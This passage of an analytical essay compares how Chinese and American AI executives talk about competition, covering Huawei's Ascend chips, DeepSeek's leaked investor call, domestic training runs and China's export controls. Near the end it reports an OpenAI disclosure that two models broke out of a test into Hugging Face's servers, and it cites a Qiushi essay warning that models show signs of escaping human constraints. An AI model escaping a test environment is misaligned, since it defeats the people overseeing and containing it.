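Ren was most enthusiastic about basic research. Huawei spends about 180 billion yuan a year on research and development, and a third of that goes to basic research with no performance targets. Without such work, he said, "we'll never catch up with the U.S." He added that basic research usually takes 10 or 20 years or longer, and that the AI revolution would take decades or even centuries. His timetable is much longer than that of anyone who expects AI to decide by 2030 which country dominates the world.

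Later in the interview Ren said there was no need to worry about chips, because stacking and clustering gave results as good as the state of the art. Schneider questions how this fits with Ren's earlier statement that the chips lagged. The two statements are compatible if Ren meant that the chips are worse but the finished systems are not, though his emphasis changed.

Schneider also thinks Huawei and Beijing have reasons to play down Huawei's abilities, since Washington may relax its controls if it doesn't feel threatened. Jensen Huang had a reason to play them up, because a formidable Huawei helped his case for selling Nvidia's chips in China. So commercial interests pushed each company's leader to describe the other company as stronger.

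That November Ren went further, telling visiting programming-contest winners that he expected a surplus of computing power, not a shortage, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei’s Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025). He may yet be right in the long run, but within a year Huawei was saying that it couldn't make nearly enough chips.

### What Huawei can deliver

Of the Chinese executives, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, talks most directly about self-reliance. In September 2025 he said that Huawei's whole AI stack, from chips to software, did not rely "on any Western ecosystem or supply chain", according to TMTPost's *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair*. Huawei had refused to make its chips compatible with Nvidia's CUDA because it feared CUDA might one day become unavailable.

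A year later Xu described self-reliance as something still to come. He told reporters in Shanghai that China had to make its chips, and the entire semiconductor supply chain behind them, fully independent, and that he believed this would happen one day. Wallstreetcn's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达* ("Huawei's Eric Xu: Ascend's share in China has passed Nvidia's") has the transcript. In 2025 he was probably thinking of what Huawei designs, and in 2026 of the factories and machines that turn a design into a chip. Huawei was not self-reliant in either year if the term includes those factories and machines.

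Huawei's main problem has also changed, from winning customers to producing enough chips. In 2025 Xu was still trying to persuade Chinese companies to train models on Ascend. He compared this to dating, because neither side can tell whether they suit each other until they try, and admitted that Huawei's tools were behind Nvidia's (Chelsea Sun's account of the same remarks). By September 2026, he said, Huawei was selling every chip it could produce, and he asked its suppliers to expand faster.

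The new Ascend 950 comes in two versions. According to Epoch AI, they share the same processor, but the 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes of data a second in and out of its memory and the 950DT moves 4. The 950PR is mainly for running models, while Huawei intends the 950DT for training them. Xu expected large deliveries of the 950DT to begin around the end of 2026, and thought many Chinese developers would train on it from 2027.

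In Huxiu's *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026) ("Huawei's rotating chairman: Ascend's share in China has passed Nvidia's"), he predicted that the worldwide supply of AI chips would not catch up with demand until around 2029, and perhaps later in China. The price of the 950PR also suggests a long shortage. Huxiu reported that it rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 80,000 by October, largely because high-bandwidth memory had become more expensive. Another Huawei executive, Richard Yu, conceded that China's advanced factories could not make enough chips for both phones and AI.

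Xu based his claim that Ascend has overtaken Nvidia in China on the sales Huawei could count, and he gave no figures. Nvidia was not hard to overtake, because both countries restricted its licensed H200 shipments to China, which made up less than 1% of its data-center revenue in the quarter before he spoke. In the following quarter, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of such products there. Market share is therefore a poor measure of self-reliance, since Huawei's share can rise when Beijing turns away a Nvidia shipment, even if Huawei makes no more chips than before.

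### Liang on Huawei's chips

Liang described Huawei from a customer's perspective in his leaked call with DeepSeek's investors. His numbers are less certain than Xu's. According to Yao (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* ("This 42-page PDF really is very 'Liang Wenfeng'"), software transcribed the recording, AI tidied the text, and the document includes a warning that some figures may be wrong. Yao couldn't find the original audio.

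In the highlights that 凤凰网科技 published, Liang says that a Huawei system built from 950s can fully replace Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 systems, at a somewhat higher price. The catch is that it takes four Huawei cards to do the work of one Nvidia card, and they arrive two years later. He would also write off a Huawei card after three years at most and an Nvidia card after five, because old Huawei cards use too much electricity to be worth running. To match one Nvidia card over its whole life, a company would then need

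4 × 5/3 ≈ 6.7 Huawei cards.

Liang can praise the hardware and still complain about the supply because a shortage of factories hurts more if each job takes several times as many chips. According to the minutes Zhang saw, Huawei's main constraint is production capacity, ahead of technology or software.

Huawei allocated 16,000 Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Liang thought it would take 200,000 to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, so DeepSeek's allocation was 8% of his estimate.

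Liang said he wanted to buy Huawei's chips to help the company build up its ecosystem, meaning the software, tools and experienced engineers that make a chip easy to use. He didn't claim the purchases were mainly for DeepSeek's benefit. ChinaTalk also reports a franker remark, that the big internet companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the transcript is accurate, Liang treated Huawei partly as an investment in China's independence while getting some of his computing power elsewhere.

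Liang's prediction about software is easier to test. He expected everyone to see within a year that developers can work with Chinese chips without trouble. He said AI can now write much of the code that used to tie developers to CUDA, and a programming language called TileLang lets them rewrite the rest quickly. Investors apparently needed convincing, since they asked more questions about training on Chinese chips than about any other topic.

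### Which models have companies trained on Chinese chips?

A company can truthfully say that its model "runs on Chinese chips" even if it did all the training on Nvidia's. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) separates three stages. In *pre-training*, which takes the most computing power, a model learns basic patterns from enormous amounts of data. *Post-training* then teaches it to follow instructions. The last stage is *inference*, when people use the trained model.

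In June 2026 Chinese chips were already common for inference, but as far as Shen could tell, nobody had pre-trained any of China's top models on them. Several companies have since reported doing more with them, according to Chi and Xu in the state-run Global Times. The table below also includes DeepSeek's V4. Its technical report names both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, according to Tencent Technology's digest of *昇腾崛起* ("The Rise of Ascend"), a 2026 book about Huawei's chips.

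| Model | Developer | What Chinese chips did | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan, a delivery company | All of the training | 50,000 domestic cards |
| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom | Everything from pre-training to inference | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs |
| Seed-OSS | ByteDance | Pre-training | Unspecified domestic chips |
| V4 | DeepSeek | Some part, alongside Nvidia | Ascend |
| M4 | MiniMax | Running the finished model | Ascend and others |

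China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview is the clearest case. The company broadcast the model's training live for three days in November, including the status of its chips. China Telecom showed that Chinese chips can handle every stage of the work, but at a scale far below the frontier. The model uses only about 17 billion parameters at a time, while Liang estimates that the largest American models use about 800 billion, or 47 times as many.

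LongCat-2.0 is more impressive as engineering, because 50,000 cards are much harder to keep working together than 8,192. ByteDance's claim covers only pre-training, although that is the hardest stage, and the company presents the run as practice for larger ones. Americans who worry about being overtaken are usually thinking of DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. DeepSeek's V4 is the only model in the table from these companies, and DeepSeek did not rely only on Chinese chips for it.

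China Telecom and Huawei adjusted the design of Xing4.1-Preview to suit Huawei's Ascend chips, which are powerful overall but weaker at some kinds of calculation. Together with other improvements, this made training 15% to 30% faster. The changes also tie the model more closely to one supplier, much as CUDA ties developers to Nvidia. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is trying to prevent such dependence with FlagOS, software that already supports 35 AI chips from 21 companies. Beijing would much rather depend on Huawei than on Nvidia, but a start-up that wants to negotiate prices may not see much difference.

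### Originality and imitation

Self-reliance in chips would not satisfy Liang. In his 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk translated, he said people often say China is one or two years behind the United States, but "the real gap is the difference between originality and imitation". He thought China would always be a follower unless that changed.

His argument is partly moral. He said that for more than 30 years Chinese companies had waited for better hardware and software to fall from the sky and then made money from applications, while Western researchers had worked hard for each advance. As China grew richer, he said, it should become "a contributor instead of freeriding".

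He thought companies like ByteDance and Tencent had plenty of money but were held back because they lacked confidence and didn't know how to organize talented people to invent things. He made a similar argument about chips, saying that Nvidia leads because a whole community of Western researchers and companies can see which technologies are coming next, while Chinese chipmakers get their information secondhand.

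DeepSeek's main example was *multi-head latent attention*, a way of compressing the data a model stores about the text it is processing. It cut memory use to between 5% and 13% of what the usual design needed. The idea came from one young researcher's personal interest, and a team spent months making it work. Liang said that innovations like this happened in America every day, and that people in Silicon Valley were surprised only because a Chinese company had produced one.

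This aim changes what counts as success. DeepSeek published the technique, which a company that wants to beat OpenAI would keep secret. Liang said that having others follow your work gives engineers a great sense of accomplishment. By his standard, DeepSeek has done well if an American lab adopts the technique, even though DeepSeek may then fall further behind in the contest to build the best model.

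Sun (2025), in *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?*, concludes that Liang Wenfeng doesn't sound like someone who wants to be a poster child for Chinese nation-building. That is fair, but he isn't indifferent to the nation, since he talked about what China should contribute. By 2026, ChinaTalk thought he had partly settled into the role of national champion, and noted that he used phrases like "historic mission" when he discussed breaking America's hold on chips. In the Chinese highlights, he calls replacing foreign chips a "historic opportunity", which sounds more commercial than patriotic. He may have said both over nearly four hours.

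### Superintelligence without a rival country

At Alibaba Cloud's annual conference in Hangzhou on September 24, 2025, Eddie Wu called AGI a certainty and described three stages on the way to artificial superintelligence. In his account, AI first learns from human knowledge, then acts in the world to help people, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them.

Wu did talk about competition, but among companies. He predicted that the world would end up with only five or six giant cloud-computing platforms, and he wanted Alibaba to be one of them. Several companies could therefore succeed, and some of them would surely be American. He promised to spend more on AI and cloud computing than Alibaba's three-year plan called for. He was addressing the customers and shareholders who would pay for this, not asking the government for help.

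Other Chinese developers state their goals in a similar way. Z.ai's slogan is about teaching machines to think like humans, and Moonshot says its mission is to find the best way to turn energy into intelligence. DeepSeek says it wants to unravel "the mystery of AGI with curiosity". None of these slogans names America, and ChinaTalk points out that DeepSeek's mission statement also doesn't mention competition, safety or the stakes for humanity.

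But mission statements are an unlikely place to find national rivalry. OpenAI's mission statement promises that AGI will benefit all of humanity and doesn't mention China either. American executives mostly bring up China when they address officials, so it is fairer to compare those remarks with what Chinese executives say about sanctions and government policy.

### Executives who do talk about rivalry

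Huawei is the best example, because American sanctions nearly destroyed parts of its business. Ren has long used a military metaphor inside the company, the "Van Fleet load", named after an American general known for firing enormous amounts of artillery in the Korean War. He means that a company with limited resources should concentrate them on one breakthrough. According to Tencent Technology's digest, He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, concluded from Jensen Huang's refusal in 2016 to license Nvidia's phone technology that a company cannot beg for core technologies or wait for them.

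Ren also used nationalist language in the *People's Daily*, saying that a unified Chinese market would "certainly break through all blockades to achieve great rejuvenation", a phrase from Xi Jinping's speeches. He was speaking to the Party's newspaper, which may have influenced his choice of words. Even so, his stated goal is to survive the blockade and catch up, rather than to keep America behind.

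Huawei's chief chip scientist, Liao Heng, even uses the word "race" to justify clusters of more than 200,000 chips, telling reporters that they must all be familiar with the AI model race going on around the world. In ifeng's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026) ("Eric Xu: Huawei Ascend's share in China has passed Nvidia's"), Liao expects six or seven Chinese labs to be training models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years. He is describing a race between companies that he is selling to.

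At the same event a reporter asked Xu about American calls to slow AI down. He replied that American labs had far more computing power and that only they knew how far they had come, so they might see dangers that people in China did not yet feel. He said China should speed up for now, and might come to agree with the Americans once it felt the same risks. Xu opposes a slowdown because China is behind. David Sacks also opposes one, but his reason is that America's lead is small. Xu's company also has a good commercial reason to want its customers to move quickly, since it sells chips and trails the market leader.

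Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company on the US Entity List since 2019, comes closest to the American pattern. He has compared his company's Spark models with specific OpenAI products and advertised that iFlytek trains them on Chinese hardware. He also treats the gap with American rivals as a national problem and wants the government to act on it. In 2024, as a deputy to China's national legislature, he proposed a national plan for developing AGI.

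Kai-Fu Lee, who ran Google's business in China and later founded the start-up 01.AI, did more than almost anyone to popularize the comparison between the two countries. His 2018 book *AI Superpowers* argued that China would be very good at applying AI, but also warned against talk of an arms race.

Chinese companies also write about sanctions in the prospectuses they publish before selling shares. Z.ai and the chip designer Moore Threads are both on the Entity List and had to tell investors how this could hurt their businesses. Readers can learn what threatens a business from a required warning about supplies, but they learn very little about whether its founders want China to win a race.

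The test for race framing separates these statements fairly well.

| Speaker | Rival country? | Finish line? | National stakes? | What he wants from the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren, 2025 | Yes | Drawing level | Yes | Rule of law and open markets |
| Xu, 2026 | Yes, when asked | No | Yes | No direct request |
| Liang, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | No direct request |
| Wu, 2025 | No | Yes, with several winners | No | No direct request |
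| Liu, 2024 | Implied | Closing the gap | Yes | A national AGI plan |

Several of these executives do talk about rivalry between the countries, naming America and describing national stakes, but they rarely describe a victory. If they describe an end point at all, it is usually catching up with America or no longer depending on American suppliers.

Their requests also differ. Ren asked the state to govern by law and let companies concentrate on creating value, a request many American executives would gladly endorse. Xu asked his suppliers, rather than the state, for more chips. Liang told investors that "the government won't give me a single cent", according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*. Yet a state investment fund for AI bought shares in DeepSeek, as Fan and Li (2026) note in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after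 viral posts*. Liang may have been right, since the fund was investing money rather than giving it away, but he still had state backing.

Existing policy already provides Huawei with orders for its products and protection, so the company does not need to ask for them in public. It may ask for more in private, where nobody can compare its words with an American company's.

### China's own export controls

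Beijing has also begun to protect the technology Chinese companies have built. On October 16, 2026, it published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on important and sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve the military or critical infrastructure.

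The rules don't affect most of the industry's foreign business. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they cover models that companies install abroad if the models contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A customer in Brazil could keep paying DeepSeek to answer its questions over the internet, but Alibaba might need a license to install an unreleased model in that customer's data center.

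China's commerce ministry gave the misuse of AI as one reason for its proposed revision of export controls, especially systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves. It called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Analysts told the Global Times that China used to depend on importing technology and now exports it too, so it has more to protect.

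Developers seem to have said less in public about the draft than consultants and lawyers, and what they said was little. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics pointed out that companies had to register the affected exports immediately, even those already under way, but that a control is usually not a ban (China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026)). Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, warned that registration could also affect cross-border investments and company takeovers. Comments on the draft closed on November 15.

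The largest developers had some warning of the October draft. In July, according to AsiaOne, officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to limit foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Such limits would be evidence that Beijing had begun to treat its best models as advantages to protect in a race. The draft does not go that far. It exempts technology that companies have already released as open source and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

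A new model is the difficult case, because nobody has published its weights yet. Liang told investors that DeepSeek would probably release even its strongest models, since he saw no advantage in keeping them closed. Under the draft, he might need the commerce ministry's approval to do that.

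## Why race language is more explicit on the American side

American executives talk about beating China far more readily than Chinese executives talk about beating America. Some of that difference may arise because American executives are heard more often. OpenAI's policy proposals and executives' Senate testimony are public. According to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*, Chinese founders tend to avoid the media and seldom get to explain their whole view of the industry.

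DeepSeek is an extreme case. *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* (Thorbecke, 2025) points out that the company publishes no long policy recommendations and doesn't send executives to global summits. A Reuters profile, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* (Fidelity, January 2025), found only two media interviews with Liang, both in the same Chinese outlet. Lily Yu, who conducted the 2024 interview, called DeepSeek the most discreet of China's seven large-model start-ups. It is therefore odd to treat Liang as a spokesman for Chinese AI.

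Translators also choose which remarks to put into English. The Low Down published only selected questions and answers from Liang's leaked investor call, noting that the transcript was "more sensitive in some areas". Readers of that version can't tell whether the omitted parts were nationalist, embarrassing, or uninteresting.

To measure the difference properly, a researcher would have to collect statements from both countries, match them by date and audience, and ask people who don't know the speakers to apply something like the test for race framing. Leach's study of Senate hearings covers only the American side and doesn't measure how common the arguments were.

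Some American and Chinese statements can be roughly matched by setting. Alexandr Wang's newspaper advertisement and Ren Zhengfei's interview in the *People's Daily* both had their country's leaders among their readers. Wang wrote that America must win a war, while Ren dismissed nobody and said he hoped to catch up. In private, Altman reportedly told intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project", while Liang told investors that his company was a year or more behind. Someone else could pick four different statements, and the two private audiences differed. But the contrast remains in these similar settings, so it is probably real, though evidence like this can't show how large it is.

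### Persuading Congress and the public

American AI companies need support from many people who can refuse it, including members of Congress, state legislators and their voters. Arguments about China suit this audience because hardly anyone in it disputes that the US must compete with China. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong, a specialist on the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, says that Americans agree on this but argue about how to compete and how much to sacrifice. By her account, even the parties' disagreement over regulation is partly about competition with China. Republicans fear that early rules will make America lose to China, and Democrats fear that a backlash against unregulated AI will weaken America later.

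Cai gives an example from Utah, where someone linked local opponents of a data center to China and later conceded there was no evidence. She thinks the accusation obscured an ordinary conflict over local interests. Cai is not a neutral observer of American politics, but Doug Kelly's claim about Chinese propaganda against data centers follows the same pattern.

Chinese companies also want things from their government, but they can ask for them in meetings, where executives don't need slogans that would also appeal to a television audience. According to the headlines in the Hoover Institution's *AI's Wider Availability Is Good for China*, the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that Beijing was consulting companies about how to stop the West from acquiring Chinese technologies and star start-ups.

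Mark Zuckerberg's changes of tone support this explanation. In 2016 he was courting the Chinese government, and in 2018 he warned angry senators about Chinese competitors. He is unlikely to have changed his beliefs about AI much in two years, but he was speaking to a different audience. More recently, Guancha.cn reports, he has argued that banning Chinese models would be a poor way to gain an advantage, and that America should fix its own bottlenecks in areas such as infrastructure. This is also what one would expect him to tell Washington, since Meta releases open models and builds data centers.

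The need to persuade the public does not fully explain race language, because executives also use it in private. Altman allegedly used it to warn intelligence officials. He may have wanted money from them, but Chinese executives also want money and chips from officials, so that motive should make them sound more like him. Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek does sound like him, and he took his proposal for a national AGI plan to China's legislature. Executives in both countries can use the argument about a rival to persuade officials, but it may simply work better in America.

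### Ahead and behind

Executives at a leading company naturally talk about losing their lead, while those at a company that is behind talk about the size of the gap. This would explain much of the contrast between American and Chinese executives without any reference to politics. Coca-Cola's and Pepsi's executives presumably think about each other's companies differently for the same reason.

The follower also has a reason to be patient. ChinaTalk points out that the follower should hope the race is far from over. If AGI is two years away, DeepSeek has probably lost already, but if it is twenty years away, being 12 to 18 months behind hardly matters.

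Liang, at least, manages his company as if he were not in a hurry. He told investors that his researchers rarely work overtime and that assigned tasks should take up no more than half their working hours. They can spend the rest on research that interests them, if there is enough computing power. ChinaTalk contrasts this with the very long hours at Silicon Valley's AI companies. Liang may have described his management too favorably, and the policy also makes it easier to recruit good researchers. Still, it suggests that he doesn't expect anyone to win everything by 2028.

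Electricity is a useful test of how being behind affects the way executives talk, because there the Americans trail China rather than lead it. OpenAI calls the problem the "electron gap", a term one would expect from a follower. But it also named China as the rival, described national stakes and asked Washington for a target and money. Being behind changed OpenAI's term for the problem but not the rest of its argument.

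Americans even use the word "race" for contests they think are over. In the June 2026 Brookings podcast, R. David Edelman asked how "we" had lost the 5G race. He blamed technical standards, manufacturing and too little investment when it mattered.

If position in the race were the main cause, Chinese executives should sound more like American ones as Chinese models catch up. There are some signs of this. In a September 2026 essay for a Beijing reading club, Zhou Li describes AI as a fierce contest among the major countries and reports that Kimi K3 ranked fourth among 189 models, ahead of one of Anthropic's. He concludes that the technological gap with America keeps narrowing. But Zhou was writing as a commentator, and executives such as Yan Junjie were still talking about their shortages in December.

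American newspapers can also add a sense of rivalry that Chinese speakers didn't express. The *Wall Street Journal* headlined its report on China's main AI conference that July "China's Top AI Event Delivers Message to the U.S.: We're Coming for You". Someone who read only the headline might think a speaker at the conference had said this.

### The political risk of saying too much

Chinese executives may stay quiet because both boasting and admitting weakness could get them into trouble at home. Boasting may reveal what they can do and provoke Washington into new controls, while admitting weakness contradicts commentators like Zhou, who tell the public that the gap is closing.

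The Chinese government began to pay close attention to AI founders in early 2025. That January it invited Liang to a symposium to give his opinion on government policy, and state television showed him sitting among mostly much older officials, academics and heads of state-owned companies. A photograph in The Korea Times' *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (2025) shows him and Tencent's Pony Ma at a symposium on private business on February 17. Thorbecke describes Liang's meeting with Xi Jinping that month as his last public appearance, at least up to November. As of April 2026, he had rarely appeared in public since the meeting, according to Digital Today.

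About two weeks after the February symposium, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might give away confidential information and that America might have them detained as bargaining chips, as many in China think it did with Meng Wanzhou, the Huawei executive whom Canada arrested at Washington's request in 2018.

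GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* reports that there was no formal ban and that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. People who went anyway had to report in detail on whom they had met, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*. All three articles about the advice rely on the *Journal*'s unnamed sources, so they do not corroborate one another.

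Such advice would make most people careful. An executive who has to account for his foreign conversations will have fewer of them, so Americans will hear less from him. But the advice can't have made Liang quiet, since he had given only two interviews before any of this happened.

#### After DeepSeek's leak

The best test of this explanation came in July 2026, when Liang's frank account of the gap became public. Two days after newspapers reported it, Fan and Li wrote for Bloomberg that DeepSeek had suspended its second funding round. The company had hoped to raise at least 10 billion yuan at a valuation of at least 480 billion. It told some prospective investors orally that they would not be signing agreements in the next few days as expected. People familiar with the matter said the suspension stemmed "in part" from Liang's frustration with the online reports about his comments, and that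 DeepSeek might resume the deal later.

ChinaTalk adds that Liang was reportedly furious and again put off his plans for a stock market listing. It suggests that someone on the call may have wanted to damage him. The Next Web's *DeepSeek pauses its second fundraising round after founder’s leaked investor comments* likewise attributes the fundraising pause to his annoyance that his private remarks had been leaked.

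The founder, who is very private, stopped talking to new investors for a while after learning that one of his investors, or someone close to one, had passed on four hours of his conversation. Founders in any country might do that, and none of this involves the government. The words "in part" allow for other causes, which could include official displeasure, but Bloomberg did not report any such displeasure.

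OECD's *DeepSeek Faces Regulatory Scrutiny After AI Chip Acquisition Leak* (2026) goes further, stating that the leak revealed DeepSeek's "illegal acquisition" of American chips and triggered scrutiny by regulators in both China and the United States. This is an entry in a database of AI incidents, and the OECD labels its summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat it as the organization's official view. The summary also says that the leak confirmed American allegations, but the leaked transcript could not confirm them because DeepSeek has never authenticated it. Investigators in either country may have taken an interest in his remark about "noncompliant chips", and someone in Washington probably did, but this is a guess.

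Some evidence suggests that Liang had not crossed a line in Beijing. Chinese news organizations, including Yicai, reported his comments about Nvidia and the American lead that same week, and ifeng Tech (凤凰网科技) published pages of highlights. A state AI fund invested in the first round, so part of the government may have known his views two months before the public did. The state-run Global Times carried Yan Junjie's complaint about computing power the following December, which suggests that editors saw nothing wrong with it.

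DeepSeek has also taken a political risk in public. In November 2025 Chen Deli, one of its senior researchers, warned about AI's "dangerous" effects on society. Thorbecke writes that this encroached on a topic Beijing had spent years trying to bury.

Liang's private remarks are better evidence than what happened afterward. If fear had been shaping what he said in public, he should have sounded very different in private. He was franker with investors and gave many more figures, but he still blamed the chip shortage, as he had in his 2024 interview, and still talked about narrowing the gap. Political caution probably explains why he says so little, but it doesn't explain why he talks about the gap when he does speak.

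### Sanctions and foreign customers

A Chinese company that called itself a champion in a contest with America would give Washington a reason to sanction it and foreign customers a reason to go elsewhere. Cai says in the interview with Guancha.cn that, after the release of Kimi K3, American officials discussed adding Chinese model companies to the Entity List or restricting American firms from hosting their models. She adds that Washington could achieve much the same without a ban, through procurement rules, security warnings and legal liability for American companies that use Chinese models.

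Customers elsewhere are also nervous about Chinese technology. Edelman told Brookings that the Europeans he heard at the Munich Security Conference worried mostly about their dependence on American technology, but they also asked whether they wanted to rely on Chinese infrastructure again, with security risks they might not be able to detect. A Chinese developer who wants their business has good reason to sound like an ordinary software supplier.

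Modest statements can also be risky for Chinese executives, because Americans can cite them in favor of export controls. In a 2025 debate at Johns Hopkins University about chip export controls, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund argued that the controls could give America an advantage and quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as evidence: "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." *US-China chip export debate highlights risks for AI leadership* (Mitchell, 2025) reports her version of the rest of his remark, that the Chinese "have to consume twice the power" to get the same results. Liang was talking about computing power, but a listener could easily think he meant electricity.

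Gorman's use of the remark was reasonable. If the founder of China's most famous AI company says chip bans are his main problem, that is good evidence that they hurt. But Liang was explaining to a Chinese business reporter why he didn't need to raise money, and less than a year later Gorman was using his answer to argue for keeping the bans. Her opponent, Paul Triolo, said most experts put Chinese companies only three months behind, and concluded that the controls were not working.

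Whatever a Chinese executive says about the gap, then, Americans on either side can use it.

| What he says | Used to argue for restrictions | Used to argue against them |
|---|---|---|
| We are short of chips | The controls work (Gorman) | China is not much of a threat, as Schneider thinks Huawei would like Washington to believe |
| We have almost caught up | China is a threat, as in the talk of banning its models after Kimi K3 | The controls have failed (Triolo) |

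An executive who can't predict which of these arguments will win may decide to say nothing. That would explain both the silence and the bland mission statements.

The evidence that fear of American sanctions restrains Chinese executives is mixed. Companies already under sanctions have less to fear, so they should speak more freely. Huawei and iFlytek, both on the Entity List, supply several of the clearest Chinese statements about national rivalry. But Z.ai is also on the list, and its slogan and its founder Tang Jie's public remarks about the gap are as restrained as anyone's. The company may be protecting its foreign customers, or Tang may just have an academic way of speaking. Fear of sanctions also explains little about Liang's private call, which foreign customers were not supposed to hear.

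### Different beliefs about AGI

People who think that the first country to build AGI will dominate the others will talk about winning, while people who think of AI as something like electricity or the internet will talk about how many factories use it. Kyle Chan, who makes this contrast in the Brookings podcast, sees an almost ideological focus on AGI in the United States and says that the Chinese are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled".

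The newsletter Sinification also contrasts a "messianic pursuit of superintelligence" in America with a more pragmatic Chinese leadership that stresses adoption. The contrast appears in its introduction to an essay by Di Dongsheng, who expects America's "AI bubble" to burst.

This may describe the two governments well, but the question here is why executives talk as they do, and several of the Chinese ones plainly believe in AGI. Liang said in 2024 that "our goal is still to go for AGI", and Jiang and Chen report in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng's grip* that he repeated this to investors in May 2026. CSET (2025) highlights an NBC News article that used Alibaba's public embrace of AGI and superintelligence to challenge the idea that China cares only about practical applications.

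Chinese companies have since become bolder about recursive self-improvement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not the superintelligence that might follow it. Eddie Wu's speech about superintelligence is hard to reconcile with that impression.

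The explanation works better if it is narrowed to whether executives think anyone can keep AGI to themselves, because people who expect AGI can disagree about that. Liang thinks nobody can. In the interviews that Reuters summarized for Fidelity, he said that OpenAI's secrecy "cannot stop others from catching up", and he called open source a cultural practice that gives a company soft power. In the leaked call he seemed to assume that AGI itself would be open. His picture of the future has no single winner. As ChinaTalk describes it, America keeps its lead in capability and China produces cheap intelligence for the whole world, much as it did with other manufactured goods.

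Amodei and Liang are trying to build the same thing, but Amodei expects a temporary lead to become a lasting one, which gives him a reason that Liang lacks to talk about a race. A difference in beliefs can also explain why Chinese executives talk the same way in private as in public, which the explanations based on fear cannot.

Belief in a decisive lead from AGI can't explain why Americans who doubt that AGI is close also use race language, so they must have other reasons. Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI is close as a distraction and kept talking about how to win. Jensen Huang's argument for selling chips depends on market share and would make sense even if AGI never arrived.

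### Leaving rivalry to the state

In China, the Communist Party is responsible for relations with the United States, so executives may reasonably think it is not their place to announce a race between the two countries. If so, the race language missing from company statements should appear in official ones.

Some official Chinese statements about AI are openly competitive. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2025 to "win the advantage" in AI. But the most prominent recent statement is less direct. On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay signed Qing Yuan on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. The writer complains that "individual countries" treat AI as a security matter and a tool, have imposed round after round of unilateral export controls, and bypass the United Nations to form exclusive clubs. This obviously refers to the United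 States, but the essay does not name it.

The essay also does not describe anything that China could win. Qing Yuan emphasizes the division between rich and poor countries. Citing the World Bank, the essay says that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of AI venture investment, while most developing countries are left out. It recommends that governments build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. By the test for race framing, the essay has an implied rival and makes many requests of other governments, but it has no finish line.

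In the passage that attracted attention abroad, Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that humans did not expect and even threaten human survival. According to a post by jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. In the same post, jacquesthibs warns that the essay may express only the journal's own view, and notes that it doesn't call for slowing down and that some Chinese readers take the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

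Eleven days later *Qiushi*'s website published a shorter version, taken from the first of the essay's three parts. It kept the World Bank's figures and the warning about human survival, but left out the complaint about export controls and exclusive clubs, which is in the second part. The omission may only reflect where the editors cut the essay. But people who read only the short version would find nothing about a conflict between China and America except a remark on their different ethical traditions.

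Official writers can be blunter. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's servers, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, signed Zhong Yan, named the company and blamed American policy for putting the market ahead of safety. It also criticized Europe for regulating too strictly. The November essay appeared three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, which might explain its politer tone. Although the July commentary accuses America of carelessness, even it says nothing about beating America.

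The Chinese state usually talks about rivalry by complaining that America is holding others back, and Ren and Xu tend to do the same, so the state is not simply saying what executives leave out. The executives may be following the government's lead, or they may all be describing the same export controls. Executives who talk about rivalry themselves, like Liu, clearly don't feel they have to leave it to the Party.

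### A useful argument or a real motive

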